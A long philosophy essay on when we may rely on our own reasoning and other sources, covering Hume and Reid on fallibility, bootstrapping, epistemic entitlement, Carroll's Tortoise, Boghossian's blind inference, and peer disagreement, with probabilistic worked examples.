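Reid imagines that he has gone through one of Euclid's proofs many times and judged it valid. He then asks how likely he is to have made a mistake. He judges it very unlikely, because the proof is short, he has nothing to gain from the result and he is practised at this kind of reasoning. Reid thought it "contrary to all rules of logic and to common sense" to claim that this second judgement weakens the first because it is only probable. Similarly, when we look into a witness's character and find nothing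 against him, we trust his testimony more.

Reid also accused Hume of counting the same doubt twice. The clerk's fallibility is the only reason his total is less than certain, so Hume can't count it again as a further reason. And if the second judgement is unfavourable, because the clerk was tired or in a hurry, the sensible response is to check the column again. A corrupt judge may still have passed a just sentence, and we find out whether he did by looking at the case. Finally, Reid knew of no rule of logic that requires the series of judgements. Sensible people know that they make mistakes, and they allow for this when they first form an opinion.

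Whether a favourable check should raise our confidence depends on how confident we were before. A clerk who sees that his record supports 96% confidence in his total should lower his confidence if he was certain, raise it if he was 90% sure, and leave it unchanged if he was already 96% sure.

Suppose the manager does not know which of two clerks wrote a slip, and thinks it equally likely to be either. One is right 92% of the time and the other is always right. Her confidence in the total on the slip should be the average, 96%, just as if she knew that a clerk who is right 96% of the time had written it. Now suppose she starts to doubt that the two are equally likely. The odds may be 60 to 40 in favour of one clerk or the other, and she has no idea which. Her confidence should be 95.2% if the odds favour the first clerk and 96.8% if they favour the second, so the average is still 96%. Adding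 more doubts of this kind would not lower her confidence.

Her uncertainty still affects what she should think later. If the total turns out to be wrong, she will know that the first clerk wrote it, and her confidence in his next total will be 92%. If she had known all along that the writer was 96% reliable, one error would not have changed her estimate.

Doubt does lower confidence when there is reason to think that the mistakes go in one direction. Roush and colleagues work this out with the law of total probability, where R is the claim that I reasoned well about q:

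P(q) = P(q | R) × P(R) + P(q | not-R) × P(not-R)

In one of their cases, I start out 90% confident of q. I then become only 80% sure that I reasoned well, and I think that if I reasoned badly, I should be 60% confident. My new confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 84%. In another case, I start out 80% confident and become only 70% sure that I reasoned well, but I think that if I reasoned badly, I was too cautious and should be 95% confident. My confidence rises to about 85%, even though I now trust my reasoning less.

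Multiplying was a mistake because a product like 0.96 × 0.96 leaves out the formula's second term, the chance that the conclusion is true even though something went wrong on the way to it. In the first case, whatever further doubts I have about R, my confidence in q is an average of 90% and 60%, so it can't fall below 60%. Hume could correctly reply that these two figures are also open to doubt, but doubt about a figure can raise it as easily as lower it. Roush and colleagues accept that belief would die out if every check revealed overconfidence and the corrections did not shrink fast enough. But they argue that only evidence about a particular reasoner could show that this happens, whereas Hume claimed that the rules of logic require it.

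Some of Hume's defenders think it is arbitrary to stop after assessing our judgements. Ted Morris asked why we don't have to assess our assessments too. Millican replies with an example in which he has solved a quadratic equation, will lose $1,000 if he got it wrong, and can buy insurance. He has got 95% of such equations right, so he should pay up to $50. A third level of judgement would be useful if he had often estimated his reliability before and later found the estimates three points too high. He should then lower the figure to 92% and pay up to $80. But he would have no reason to change his solution, which is still more than ten times as likely as any other. Few people have a record of how well they assess themselves, and at the next level up there are almost certainly no data.

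On Roush's similar account, we should recalibrate again only if we have evidence about ourselves that we haven't already used. The eyewitness who went from 95% to 70% would next need to know how often people who made the same correction are right. Each round needs a narrower class of cases than the last, so the data soon run out, perhaps after a single step. We can therefore answer Morris's question without dogmatism by saying that we stop because we have no further evidence, and resume if we find some.

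### Checks that cannot fail

Millican mentions in passing a complication that is more serious for the inductive answer than the regress. To count how many equations he has solved correctly, he has to know which solutions were correct. Unless he can check them with a teacher, a computer or some practical result, he can only solve them again.

William Alston discussed this kind of epistemic circularity in 1986. Suppose someone defends the reliability of sense perception by listing occasions when she seemed to see rain and it was raining. The list may be long and the induction good, and the argument is not circular in the ordinary sense, because "perception is reliable" is not among its premises. But she used perception to find out that it was raining. Alston held that such an argument could still justify its conclusion, provided that perception really is reliable and that we may rely on it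 without first having shown this. He was troubled that a crystal-ball gazer could compile an equally impressive list by using the ball both to make claims and to check them.

Jonathan Vogel gave the best-known example in 2000. A driver called Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge, which is accurate, although she has never checked it. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "full" when the tank was full, so it was right this time. After a few weeks of this, she has recorded only successes and infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Each step looks acceptable on its own, but she has plainly learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable.

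Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge or as justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no evidence that the process is reliable. Roxanne's gauge is reliable, so on that theory she knows how much fuel she has, and the rest of her reasoning is just observation, simple deduction and induction. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory that lets us gain knowledge from a source before we know that it is reliable. Any such theory seems to make knowledge of the source's reliability far too easy to get. But if we had to know first that the source was reliable, it is difficult to see how we could ever begin to gain knowledge from it.

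Michael Titelbaum argued in 2010 that Roxanne is running a no-lose investigation, one that can support the gauge but could never count against it. The gauge will agree with itself every time, whether it is good or stuck on "full". Since the successes are equally likely either way, Bayes' rule implies that they don't change the probability that the gauge is good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worse case, in which a doctor has evidence that he is unreliable. He scores each of his past diagnoses as correct because he is confident of it, builds an excellent record this way, and decides that the record outweighs the evidence against him. A rule that made him adjust each diagnosis for his expected unreliability would stop him, because he could never score them all as correct. It is less clear that the rule would stop someone like Roxanne, who starts with no evidence about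 reliability.

Reliabilists have replied in two ways. James Van Cleve accepted in 2003 that knowledge can be this easy, because he thought the only alternative was scepticism. This is hard to accept, since it means that Roxanne really does find out that her gauge is reliable just by looking at it. Hilary Kornblith argued in 2009 that a reliabilist need not accept it. Bootstrapping would lead to the conclusion that any gauge is reliable, even a broken one, so it is not a reliable way of finding out which gauges work, and by the reliabilist's own standard it yields no knowledge. This seems the better reply, although it brings back the reference class problem. Bootstrapping always gives the right answer for Roxanne's gauge, which happens to be good. It is unreliable only when we consider gauges in general, and the reliabilist has to explain why that is the right class.

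Roxanne can avoid the circularity by checking the gauge against something else. She could run the tank dry, put in a measured amount at the pump and see whether the gauge shows that amount. The check works because a faulty gauge would probably fail it. Suppose she starts out thinking that the gauge is equally likely to be good or faulty, and that a good gauge would match the pump 95% of the time and a faulty one only 25% of the time, by chance. Each match then multiplies the odds that the gauge is good by 3.8, so three matches raise the probability from 50% to about 98%.

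She now relies on the pump and on her eyes to read it, but an inspector can test the pump and an optician can test her eyes. We can check many sources this way, because no test has to assume that the thing it tests is reliable. But we can't test all our sources at once, because we would have nothing left to test them with. Reid concluded that we must trust our faculties before we can reason about them.

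### How to build a useful record

An independent check needs answers from a source other than the process under test. An auditor can mix columns whose totals she already knows into the clerk's ordinary work, preferably without telling him which they are, since he might take more care over them. She should also choose the columns herself. If she waits for customers to complain, she will hear from those he overcharged but seldom from those he undercharged, and will miss about half of his errors if he errs equally often in each direction. A record built from complaints therefore falls short of the history of "all the instances" that Hume asked for.

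The simplest test gives a single figure, but people are surer of some answers than of others. To make a calibration curve, the tester groups the answers by how confident the person was and works out what proportion of each group was correct. Suppose the clerk said he was 99% sure of 60 of his 100 totals and got 57 of them right, and said he was 80% sure of the other 40 and got them all right. His overall score of 97% doesn't show that he was overconfident in the first group, where he scored 95%, and underconfident in the second. With the curve, the manager can apply Roush's rule, lowering the clerk's 99% and raising his 80%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists find that high confidence tends on average to be overconfidence, but the curves also vary with the individual, the skill and the circumstances, so an average curve for the public is a poor substitute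 for the clerk's own.

A reasoner can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who always gives a probability of 1/7 that a randomly drawn number is divisible by 7 is perfectly calibrated, but he tells us nothing we didn't know before he looked at the number.

Often nobody knows the right answer, and the best available check is to derive it again. How much this helps depends on whether the two derivations could share a mistake. Suppose two clerks are each right 96% of the time, their errors are independent, and one in ten pairs of wrong totals happens to coincide. If they agree, their total is about 99.98% likely to be right. Suppose instead that 3% of columns contain a trap that fools both clerks in the same way, and that otherwise each slips 1% of the time. Each clerk is still right about 96% of the time, but their agreement raises the probability only to 97%, and a hundred more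 clerks with the same training would hardly improve it. Using a different method, such as a calculator, would be a better check.

A record also goes out of date when the problems change. A clerk who thinks 7 and 8 make 16 could have a perfect score on columns where he never has to add those two digits, but that score would be no guide to his accuracy on the first column where he does. When he moves to longer columns or a new currency, the manager should test him again on the new work. She can keep some of her trust if she has reason to think the new task calls for the same skills, but she can't apply her old figure unchanged.

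A record of success takes time to build. By Laplace's rule, the clerk needs 98 correct totals in a row before the manager can be 99% confident that the next will be correct, and 9,998 before the manager can be 99.99% confident.

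## The axiomatic answer: trust taken as a starting point

A manager who compiles a record of her clerk's totals has to read the slips, remember the earlier results and count them. If she instead checks a proof that his method works, she has to follow each step and remember the earlier ones. Either way, she relies on her own eyes, memory and reasoning, and neither the record nor the proof shows that those are reliable.

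She could look for support for them too, but that support would be incomplete in the same way. Wright (2004), in *On Epistemic Entitlement*, gives the example of counting the books on a shelf and getting 26. The count is good only if he counted correctly, his eyes and memory were working, and no book appeared or vanished unnoticed. He could have his eyes tested, but he would then have to trust them to read the optician's report.

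Either nobody is justified in believing anything, or we may rely on at least one source without first showing that it is reliable. If we always had to show this first, by a proof or a record, we could never begin, because showing it requires using some source. Using the same source would mean relying on it too early. Using another would mean first showing that it is reliable, which takes yet another source. We have only a few, so we would soon come back to one we had already used.

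Sceptics can accept the first alternative, though they can't argue for it without relying on their own reasoning. For everyone else, the argument establishes that we must start with some trust. It doesn't identify which sources to trust or show that any of them is reliable.

### Reid's first principle

Thomas Reid made this trust one of his first principles, truths that we accept without inferring them from others. The seventh principle on his list in *Judgment*, another of his *Essays* of 1785, is that the natural faculties by which we distinguish truth from error are not fallacious. Other principles are about the world, for instance that the events we clearly remember really happened. Rysiew (2011) argues in *Reid's First Principle #7* that the seventh is special because it is completely general and distinctively epistemological.

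Reid thought it was impossible to prove this principle. Even a mathematical demonstration wouldn't help, because we would have to trust our faculties to judge it. He compared the attempt to testing a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest, and thought Descartes had mistakenly tried to prove it. He told sceptics who trust reason but not the senses that both came from the same workshop, so if the maker supplied one faulty article, the other may be faulty too.

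It is unclear whether Reid's principle is a premise or a rule of conduct. He wrote that whenever we accept something as evident, the truth of our faculties is "as it were, one of the premises". But he also observed that this premise governs everyone's opinions, even though people think about it only when considering scepticism. That sounds more like a rule people follow without putting it into words.

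If this trust is a premise, someone can ask what supports it. Reid usually answered that first principles are self-evident. Alston (1985), in *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, objects that Reid confused the general principle with the particular beliefs that fall under it. When I look at a tree, it is evident to me that there is a tree, but it doesn't follow that it is also evident that perception is generally reliable. Applying a premise about the quality of our reasoning would also take more reasoning, which leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll made famous.

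Alston finds a better idea elsewhere in Reid. Since we can't test our basic faculties without using them, the only question left is the practical one of whether to go along with them willingly. Alston thinks we should, because we couldn't prove even perfect faculties reliable, and so the lack of a proof is no reason to suspect ours.

On this reading, the principle permits us to reason but provides no evidence that our conclusions are true. Permission is enough for the clerk while he is adding, because he works from the figures. The manager has only his slip, and a general permission to use her own faculties gives her no evidence of how likely his total is to be right.

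### Four modern versions

Tyler Burge thinks the manager doesn't need a linking premise. He introduced the term "epistemic entitlement" in 1993. On his account, even young children can be entitled to rely on their eyes without being able to say why they should. Burge also applied the idea to what other people tell us. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept anything they understand that is presented to them as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. The manager may therefore believe the clerk's total before she knows anything about his record. She loses the entitlement if she learns, for example, that he has been stealing from the till.

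Burge, who later extended his account to proofs by computer, defended the principle without appeal to experience. He argued, roughly, that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source. But a rational person may have good reasons to lie. Graham (2018) raises three doubts about Burge's defence in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*.

Wright uses the word "entitlement" for something else, and Graham and Pedersen, in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, treat his project and Burge's as distinct. Wright is concerned with the presuppositions of an inquiry, which are the claims we can't doubt in advance without also doubting that the inquiry is any good. "My eyes are working now" is a presupposition of counting the books. We are entitled to a presupposition if it meets two conditions:

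- We have no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
- Any attempt to justify it would depend on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

We lose the entitlement if we find good reason to think the presupposition is false, and we never had it if we could have checked the presupposition in a more secure way.

Wright's entitlement is a right to trust the presupposition, and he distinguishes trust from believing it on evidence and from merely acting as if it were true. A starving Robinson Crusoe should eat the strange fruit on his island because he will die if he doesn't, and he can do so with no opinion on whether it is edible. But nobody can rationally conclude from looking out of the window that it is snowing while having no opinion on whether their eyes work.

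If our conclusions depend on things we merely trust, perhaps we merely trust the conclusions too. Wright compares this worry to rising damp, and replies that the lack of evidence for what we trust affects only our claim to know that we know. If my eyes are in fact working, I have good evidence that it is snowing, even though I have no evidence that they are working. That may be so, but it doesn't help me decide how confident to be. Jenkins (2007), in *Entitlement and rationality*, examines several defences of the claim that Wright's entitlement makes acceptance epistemically rational, and concludes that none succeeds.

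Under Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, if it seems to you that p, and you have no specific grounds for doubting the appearance, you have at least some justification for believing p. Huemer (2011), in *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms*, argues that you can't be required to check your appearances first, because you could check them only by using other appearances. So if there seems to be a squirrel in the garden, you have some justification for believing there is one, and you don't need any belief about your reliability. A specific ground for doubt, such as learning that someone has been putting toy squirrels on lawns, can defeat this justification.

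Huemer writes that we start by trusting ourselves and that others have to earn our trust, so he gives other people's appearances no weight of their own. Unlike Burge, he thinks the manager needs some reason to believe that clerks usually add correctly. In practice she has plenty of such reasons, so the two views would seldom lead her to act differently.

In *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, Enoch and Schechter ask what distinguishes the basic methods we may rely on, such as memory, from those we may not, such as wishful thinking. They answer that rationality requires some projects of us, including explaining the world around us, deciding what to do and planning for the future. If we can succeed in such a project by using a method, and can't succeed if the method is ineffective, then we are justified in using it as basic unless something defeats the justification.

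Modus ponens meets both conditions. Suppose you plan to take the bus if it rains. To carry out the plan, you have to see that it is raining and conclude that it is time to take the bus. If such inferences were unreliable, nobody could plan for contingencies. Enoch and Schechter illustrate the idea with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's story of a blind man lost in the mountains, who feels his way along a path with his stick. He doesn't know where the path leads, but if anything can save him, following it can.

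The story also suggests an objection. The blind man has a good reason to follow the path but no reason to believe it will save him. A method can likewise be useful, or even necessary, without leading to the truth. Enoch and Schechter reply that their account covers only basic methods and required projects, and that nobody successfully explains the world if all their beliefs are wildly wrong. This connects the method more closely with truth than in the blind man's case, but it doesn't show that we succeed in explaining the world. Mikayla Kelley has since proposed a less pragmatic version, based on what we need to be successful inquirers.

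Enoch and Schechter don't give a full theory of what defeats the justification. Conflict with other justified methods can defeat it, but they leave open whether a justified belief that a basic method is unreliable would also defeat it.

### What we learn when a witness says p

Huemer's view resembles dogmatism, a theory of perception associated with James Pryor. It holds that when something appears to be so, the appearance can justify you in believing it, even if you had no prior reason to think your eyes reliable. Stewart Cohen and Roger White have objected that this conflicts with probability theory. Jehle and Weatherson (2012) set out the theorem behind the objection in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*.

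Let S be the claim that a witness says p. The conditional S → p, "if the witness says p, then p", is false only when the witness says p and p is false. So:

P(S → p is false) = P(S and not-p)

P(S → p is false | S) = P(S and not-p) ÷ P(S)

Since P(S) is at most 1, dividing a probability by it can't give a smaller number. Learning that the witness says p therefore can't make the conditional more probable, and usually makes it less probable.

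Suppose there is a 50% chance that the witness says p, and a 5% chance that he says it and it is false. In 100 such cases, he is silent in 50, speaks truly in 45 and speaks falsely in 5. The conditional is true in all but the last 5, so its probability is 95%. Once he speaks, we can rule out the 50 silent cases. The conditional is true in 45 of the remaining 50, so its probability falls to 90%.

His statement may still be strong evidence for p. If p is true in 5 of the 50 cases where he says nothing, the probability of p was 50% before he spoke and is now 90%.

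Once we know that the witness said p, the conditional "if he says p, then p" is true exactly when p is true. Our confidence in p after hearing him therefore can't be higher than our earlier confidence in the conditional. To end up 90% sure of p, we must have been at least 90% sure of the conditional before he spoke. This is a problem for a dogmatist who claims that we can start without such confidence and acquire it by listening to him.

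But we can be confident in the conditional without trusting the witness. Suppose he says p in only one case in 100, and is right half the time when he does. The conditional starts out 99.5% probable, because he rarely says p, and falls to 50% when he does. Our trust in him depends instead on how probable we think p is, supposing he says it. A Bayesian needs an opinion about this before the witness speaks, but the opinion needn't come from evidence. Wright could therefore accept the theorem and say that the opinion begins as trust.

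The theorem applies when we learn only that the witness said p. If we then check p in some other way, as Roxanne could check her fuel gauge at the pump, the result can make us trust him more.

Jehle and Weatherson defend dogmatism by pointing out that the theorem depends on classical logic, in which every claim is either true or false. Intuitionistic logic does not guarantee that a claim or its negation holds, so the probabilities of the two can add up to less than 1. Jehle and Weatherson construct a model in which learning S raises the probability of the conditional to 1, however low it was before.

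The dogmatist doesn't even have to accept intuitionistic logic. Suppose someone is 90% confident in classical logic and 10% confident in intuitionistic logic. If classical logic is correct, she uses the figures above. If intuitionistic logic is correct, she thinks there is a 10% chance that S and the conditional both hold, and no chance that only one does. Her overall confidence in the conditional is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10%, or 86.5%. Her confidence in S is 46%, and her confidence that both hold is 41.5%. When she learns S, her confidence in the conditional rises to 41.5 ÷ 46, or about 90.2%. Jehle and Weatherson prove that such cases exist for any level of confidence in classical logic short of certainty.

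This answers the charge that dogmatism is incoherent. But it doesn't show that she can do without prior trust, because her intuitionistic figures already make p certain if the witness says it.

### Oracles, dice and astrology

If trust may be taken as a starting point, it seems anyone could adopt trust in an oracle or in astrology as an axiom and claim the same right to it. Pedersen discusses what he calls the generality problem for Wright's account in *Entitlements, good and bad*.

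Wright's own test case is a man who tries to predict the winners at Newmarket by rolling a pair of dice for each horse. His project presupposes that the dice work. But he isn't entitled to presuppose this, because he can compare his predictions with the results, and his ability to read the results is more secure than his trust in the dice. An astrologer who predicts next week's events is in the same position.

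Burge and Huemer exclude such methods less directly. Burge's Acceptance Principle allows a traveller to believe what an oracle's priestess tells her, as she may believe anyone else, but she must stop when she has stronger reasons against it. Huemer would require the traveller to have a reason to trust the priestess first. But if it simply seems to someone that the stars govern her life, his principle gives her some justification for believing it until she finds grounds for doubt.

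Reid could answer that trust in our senses and memory is part of human nature. Everyone has it from infancy, and nobody can give it up in practice or live without it. None of this is true of trust in astrology. Alston points out that we know these facts largely through perception, so they can't independently show that perception is reliable. An important difference remains, which is that astrologers rely on perception to read their star charts, while perception doesn't rely on astrology.

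An oracle is harder to exclude if nobody can check its pronouncements, for example because they are all about spirits that leave no trace. We could have no evidence that it was wrong, and we could only try to check it by consulting it again. Wright considers a similar case, a supposed faculty of intuition about possible worlds that are completely cut off from ours. He thinks we may turn out to be entitled to trust our basic judgements about what is possible, but that this wouldn't entitle us to any particular theory of what possible worlds are. He admits that it is unclear what would stop somebody from claiming an entitlement to believe in wood spirits.

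Enoch and Schechter can exclude the uncheckable oracle, since no project that rationality requires depends on it. They have more trouble with an imaginary community whose most basic method is counter-induction, expecting that whatever has usually happened will not happen next. If its members can't predict or explain anything when this method fails, they meet one of the two conditions for being justified in using it. But they can't succeed by using it either, so they are not justified. Enoch and Schechter call this an extreme case of bad epistemic luck.

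The drawback of this answer is that our justification depends on facts we may be unable to discover. Someone systematically deceived by a demon may not be justified in making the inferences we are justified in making, even if everything seems the same to her. Enoch and Schechter find this unwelcome but accept it, because they think any plausible theory will have a consequence like this. Their answer also depends on which projects rationality requires, and they suspect that nothing more basic can explain why it requires them.

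So the objection is weak when the oracle makes testable predictions. When it does not, only Enoch and Schechter have a firm reply, and their reply would not help someone who believes the oracle discover her mistake.

### Taking something on trust with care

Someone who has to take something on trust can limit the risk by assuming as little as possible, because a smaller assumption has fewer ways to be wrong. A clerk, for example, can assume only that he knows the hundred sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 and the rule for carrying. He can then check any total with these, so he doesn't need to assume that his totals are always right, which is probably false. Logicians make a similar choice when they add an axiom to a formal system stating that the system is sound, since they can add a stronger or a weaker version.

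Stating the assumption also helps. If two clerks work from the same smudged photocopy and each reports "8,316, assuming I read the copy correctly", the manager can see that they may have made the same mistake.

The next step is to check the assumption against everything else we believe, including what we have learned by relying on it. Alston notes that our faculties could have failed this test. We might have remembered discovering facts that show memory to be unreliable, or studied perception scientifically and found no regular connection between what we see and what is there. Instead, what we learn by using our faculties generally supports trusting them. This is a better test than Roxanne's comparison of her gauge with itself, which the gauge could not fail. It still isn't proof, because a systematically misleading source could also be consistent.

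Finally, we can decide in advance what would make us give the assumption up. A believer in astrology could ask for twenty predictions, each with a 50% chance of coming true by luck, and agree to stop consulting the astrologer if fewer than fifteen are right. Someone who only guessed would get fifteen or more right about 2% of the time. The believer should choose the threshold before seeing the results, because it is easy to make excuses for a low score afterwards.

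Nobody can set such a test for reasoning as a whole, because they would have to reason about the result. But people do find that they should stop trusting particular abilities, such as their memory for names or their arithmetic late at night.

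## The view that the reasons count and the conclusion adds nothing

Anyone who relies on an output needs a linking premise, whether from a proof, a track record or an initial trust. But a clerk adding up a column of forty figures relies on the figures themselves, not on an output. If he adds them correctly, they establish the total. Some philosophers infer that "I got 8,316" gives him no further reason to believe that the column sums to 8,316. On their view, nothing turns a reasoner's own conclusion into evidence, so it is a mistake to ask what does.

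On this view, a good argument doesn't need a premise about the person who gives it, and such a premise would be worthless even to someone who had it. Lewis Carroll gave the classic argument for the first claim in 1895.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* is a short dialogue about a piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- A: If two things each equal a third, they also equal one another.
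- B: Two sides of this triangle each equal a third line.
- Z: Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that if they are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing link, and the Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes it down with the other premises:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

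Achilles thinks that anyone who accepts A, B and C has to accept Z. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if", and that someone might fail to see that it is true. He is willing to grant it too, once it is in the notebook:

- D: If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

Achilles now warns that Logic will force the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that whatever Logic tells him is worth writing down, and dictates E. When the narrator passes by some months later, they have recorded a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

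The Tortoise grants every premise that Achilles asks for. But after granting each one, he still has to infer the conclusion, Z, and accepting another premise is no substitute for inferring it. If every inference needed a premise stating that the inference is good, nobody would ever complete one.

The dialogue appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, although it is now a classic. Philosophers usually take it to show that we follow rules of inference and don't believe them as premises. In the small proof system for propositional logic, for example, the axioms are formulas, but modus ponens is a rule that permits us to write down a new line. Without the rule, we could add axioms for ever and never derive anything from them. Töndury (2007), in *The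 Justification of Deductive Inference*, finds the current consensus in a remark by John Pollock and Joseph Cruz that modus ponens can guide our reasoning even if we have no beliefs about which rules we use.

Carroll's argument limits what a linking premise can do. When the manager concludes that the column sums to 8,316 because the clerk returned 8,316 and his totals are right, she makes an inference of her own. She can't support this inference by adding "I concluded that the column sums to 8,316, and my conclusions are right", because she would need another inference to use that premise. At some point she must reason without treating her own reasoning as evidence.

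A reasoner doesn't need a theory of logic to reason well. Martin, in *The Epistemology of Logic*, distinguishes being able to reason well from being justified in endorsing a logic. A soundness proof helps justify endorsing a logic, but people made good inferences long before anyone had such a proof.

### Blind but blameless inference

If a premise can't make an inference good, something else must. The philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed an answer in *Blind Reasoning*, his 2003 symposium with Timothy Williamson. He imagines learning from a schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees from a calendar that it is the 20th and concludes that she is playing today. He asks what justifies this inference.

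A reasoner can take a valid step and still be guessing. Suppose someone knows only that x, y and z are positive whole numbers and that n is a whole number greater than 2, and concludes that xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. By Fermat's Last Theorem, this step never leads from a truth to a falsehood, but someone who had never heard of the theorem would only be guessing.

Perhaps, then, the reasoner must also be able to tell that the step is good. Boghossian argues that nobody could meet this requirement. Suppose the concertgoer knows that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To apply this to his own inference, he has to reason, "If this inference is by modus ponens, it is valid. It is by modus ponens, so it is valid." That is another inference by modus ponens, so he would already have to be justified in using the rule.

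Crispin Wright suggested, without endorsing the idea, that seeing that a conclusion follows might justify us in accepting it directly, just as looking at the sky justifies us in believing that it is blue. Boghossian replied that "if the premises are true, the conclusion must be" is too far from "I am justified in believing the conclusion" for us to get from one to the other without an inference.

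Boghossian concludes that some inferences must be blind, meaning that they can justify a conclusion even if the reasoner can say nothing in their favour. They must also be blameless, which rules out guesses. He explains how inferences can be both by appealing to what it takes to have a concept. On his account, nobody can think an "if … then" thought unless they are disposed to infer by modus ponens. Reasoners couldn't have investigated the rule first, because they would have had no "if" thoughts to investigate it with, so we can't blame them for using it without investigating it.

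This explanation might excuse bad inferences as well as good ones. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules. From A we may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" we may infer B. Together, the rules let us infer anything from anything. Boghossian thinks that nobody could follow them, and so that nobody has the concept. But he admits that people do have other concepts that involve bad inferences. Anyone who uses the ethnic slur "boche" is ready to infer that a person is cruel from the fact that he is German. Boghossian therefore excludes concepts that only people with a particular belief about the world can have, such as "boche", which requires believing that Germans are cruel. The concept of a neutrino is not excluded, because a physicist who doubts that neutrinos exist can still have it.

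In the other half of the symposium, Williamson objects that people can have a concept while rejecting the inferences that supposedly define it. A logician might decide on theoretical grounds that modus ponens sometimes fails and still use the word "if" as competently as anyone. Boghossian answers this objection, and a similar one by Paolo Casalegno, in *Inferentialism and the Epistemology of Logic* (2012). He has argued that someone who found such a basic rule utterly implausible in itself would have lost full command of the ordinary concept and be using a similar one.

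In *Meaning and Justification*, Schechter and Enoch argue that facts about meaning or concepts can't fundamentally explain why we are justified in using modus ponens. Their own explanation is based on the projects that rationality requires of us. Blameless people can also be wrong, which seems to be another weakness. Boghossian leaves open whether a blameless inference must also be valid.

Boghossian himself later warned, in *What is inference?* (2012), that a correct account of inference might undermine his story about concepts. Wright's *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* (2023) discusses Boghossian's more recent turn to intuition. If inferring means following a rule, the regress may return, because following a rule seems to require recognising that it applies to the case in front of us, which looks like a further inference. Wright (2012) considers whether it would help to treat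 the process as happening below the level of conscious thought. Boghossian thinks it would not, at least if we want to understand reasoning as something a person does.

Other philosophers disagree about how blind an inference can be. Leite holds that we can justify a belief by inferring it from a premise only if we justifiably believe that the premise supports it, and he denies that this leads to a vicious regress. Rosa's *Reasoning without regress* finds that several recent attempts to keep such a requirement all fail. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues that people regularly make inferences without representing what they are responding to or why. For example, someone might conclude that a friend is upset without knowing which cues led to that conclusion. This dispute is about what justifies a basic inference, and nobody in it thinks that the Tortoise needs more premises.

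### Counting the same reasons twice

A premise about the reasoner could be useful even if the argument doesn't need it. A woman who has worked through an argument for p also knows that she concluded p. If she is usually right, her having concluded p looks like additional evidence for it. The objection is that treating it as additional evidence would count her reasons twice.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. A barometer is low before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, so a low reading makes rain 80% likely. A forecaster who looks at nothing else predicts rain whenever the barometer is low, so his prediction also makes rain 80% likely. For someone who has both the reading and the prediction, rain is still 80% likely, because the forecaster only passes on what the barometer showed. Someone who treated the two as independent would multiply the odds by 4 twice and get 16 to 1, or about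 94%, which is too high. If the forecaster sometimes misread the barometer, his prediction would be weaker evidence by itself, and would still add nothing for someone who had read the barometer correctly. Statisticians say the reading screens off the prediction.

On this view, a reasoner's conclusion depends on her reasons and adds no further evidence. Suppose you work out your share of a restaurant bill and get $43. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, points out that noticing that you got $43 shouldn't change your confidence in that answer. You should become more confident if a reliable friend also gets $43, because her answer is a check on yours, which your own answer can't be. Recalibrating your confidence is not an exception, since it replaces your original confidence instead of adding to it.

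Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes what would happen if our own opinions could outweigh the evidence for them. Suppose someone studies the evidence for a hypothesis and becomes 70% confident. If her confidence settled how confident she should be, 70% would be right, but so would 90% if she had misread the evidence and become 90% confident. She could never misjudge the evidence, because forming any opinion would make it reasonable.

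However, the screening-off argument assumes that we know what our reasons support. A barometer reading screens off the forecast only for someone who knows what the reading means. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio gives the analogy of hearing a Madame Babineaux speak French. Even if you heard her yourself, you should listen to what other people think she said, especially if your French is rusty. Similarly, someone with all the evidence may still need help seeing what follows from it. Only a logically omniscient reasoner could always ignore the conclusions others draw from the same evidence.

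### Alison and Ben

Other people's conclusions seem to matter even when our own argument is a valid deduction. In an example from Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc.*, an impeccable source tells Alison two things about a party:

1. Karla went if and only if Kayla didn't.
2. Either Kayla went, or Layla and Lola both went.

Alison correctly concludes that if Layla didn't go, neither did Karla. If Layla didn't go, then Layla and Lola didn't both go, so Kayla must have gone, and therefore Karla didn't.

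Alison then learns that her friend Ben accepts both premises but doubts that her conclusion follows. Ben has a long and excellent record with such problems. Alison makes mistakes at least as often as he does, even when she seems to see clearly why a conclusion follows. Many people think she should become much less confident.

If only the reasons count, it is hard to see why Ben's doubt should matter to Alison. He hasn't challenged the premises, and nothing about his record could make a valid argument invalid. Alison could apparently reason that the premises are true, so her conclusion is true, so Ben is wrong this time. Christensen calls this the Quick Argument and objects that she would be dismissing Ben's doubt by using the reasoning he doubts.

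The Quick Argument would be fine in other circumstances. Suppose Ben had never heard the premises and doubted the conclusion only because such claims had been true of just one in five parties in their circle. Alison would then have better evidence than Ben, and his doubt would give her no reason to think she had reasoned badly.

In the original case, Ben's record matters because it bears on whether Alison followed the argument correctly. Suppose the two have disagreed about 100 similar problems, Ben turned out to be right about 50 of them, and Alison's reasoning always seemed equally clear to her, whether it was valid or not. If she had used the Quick Argument every time, she would have dismissed Ben 50 times when he was right.

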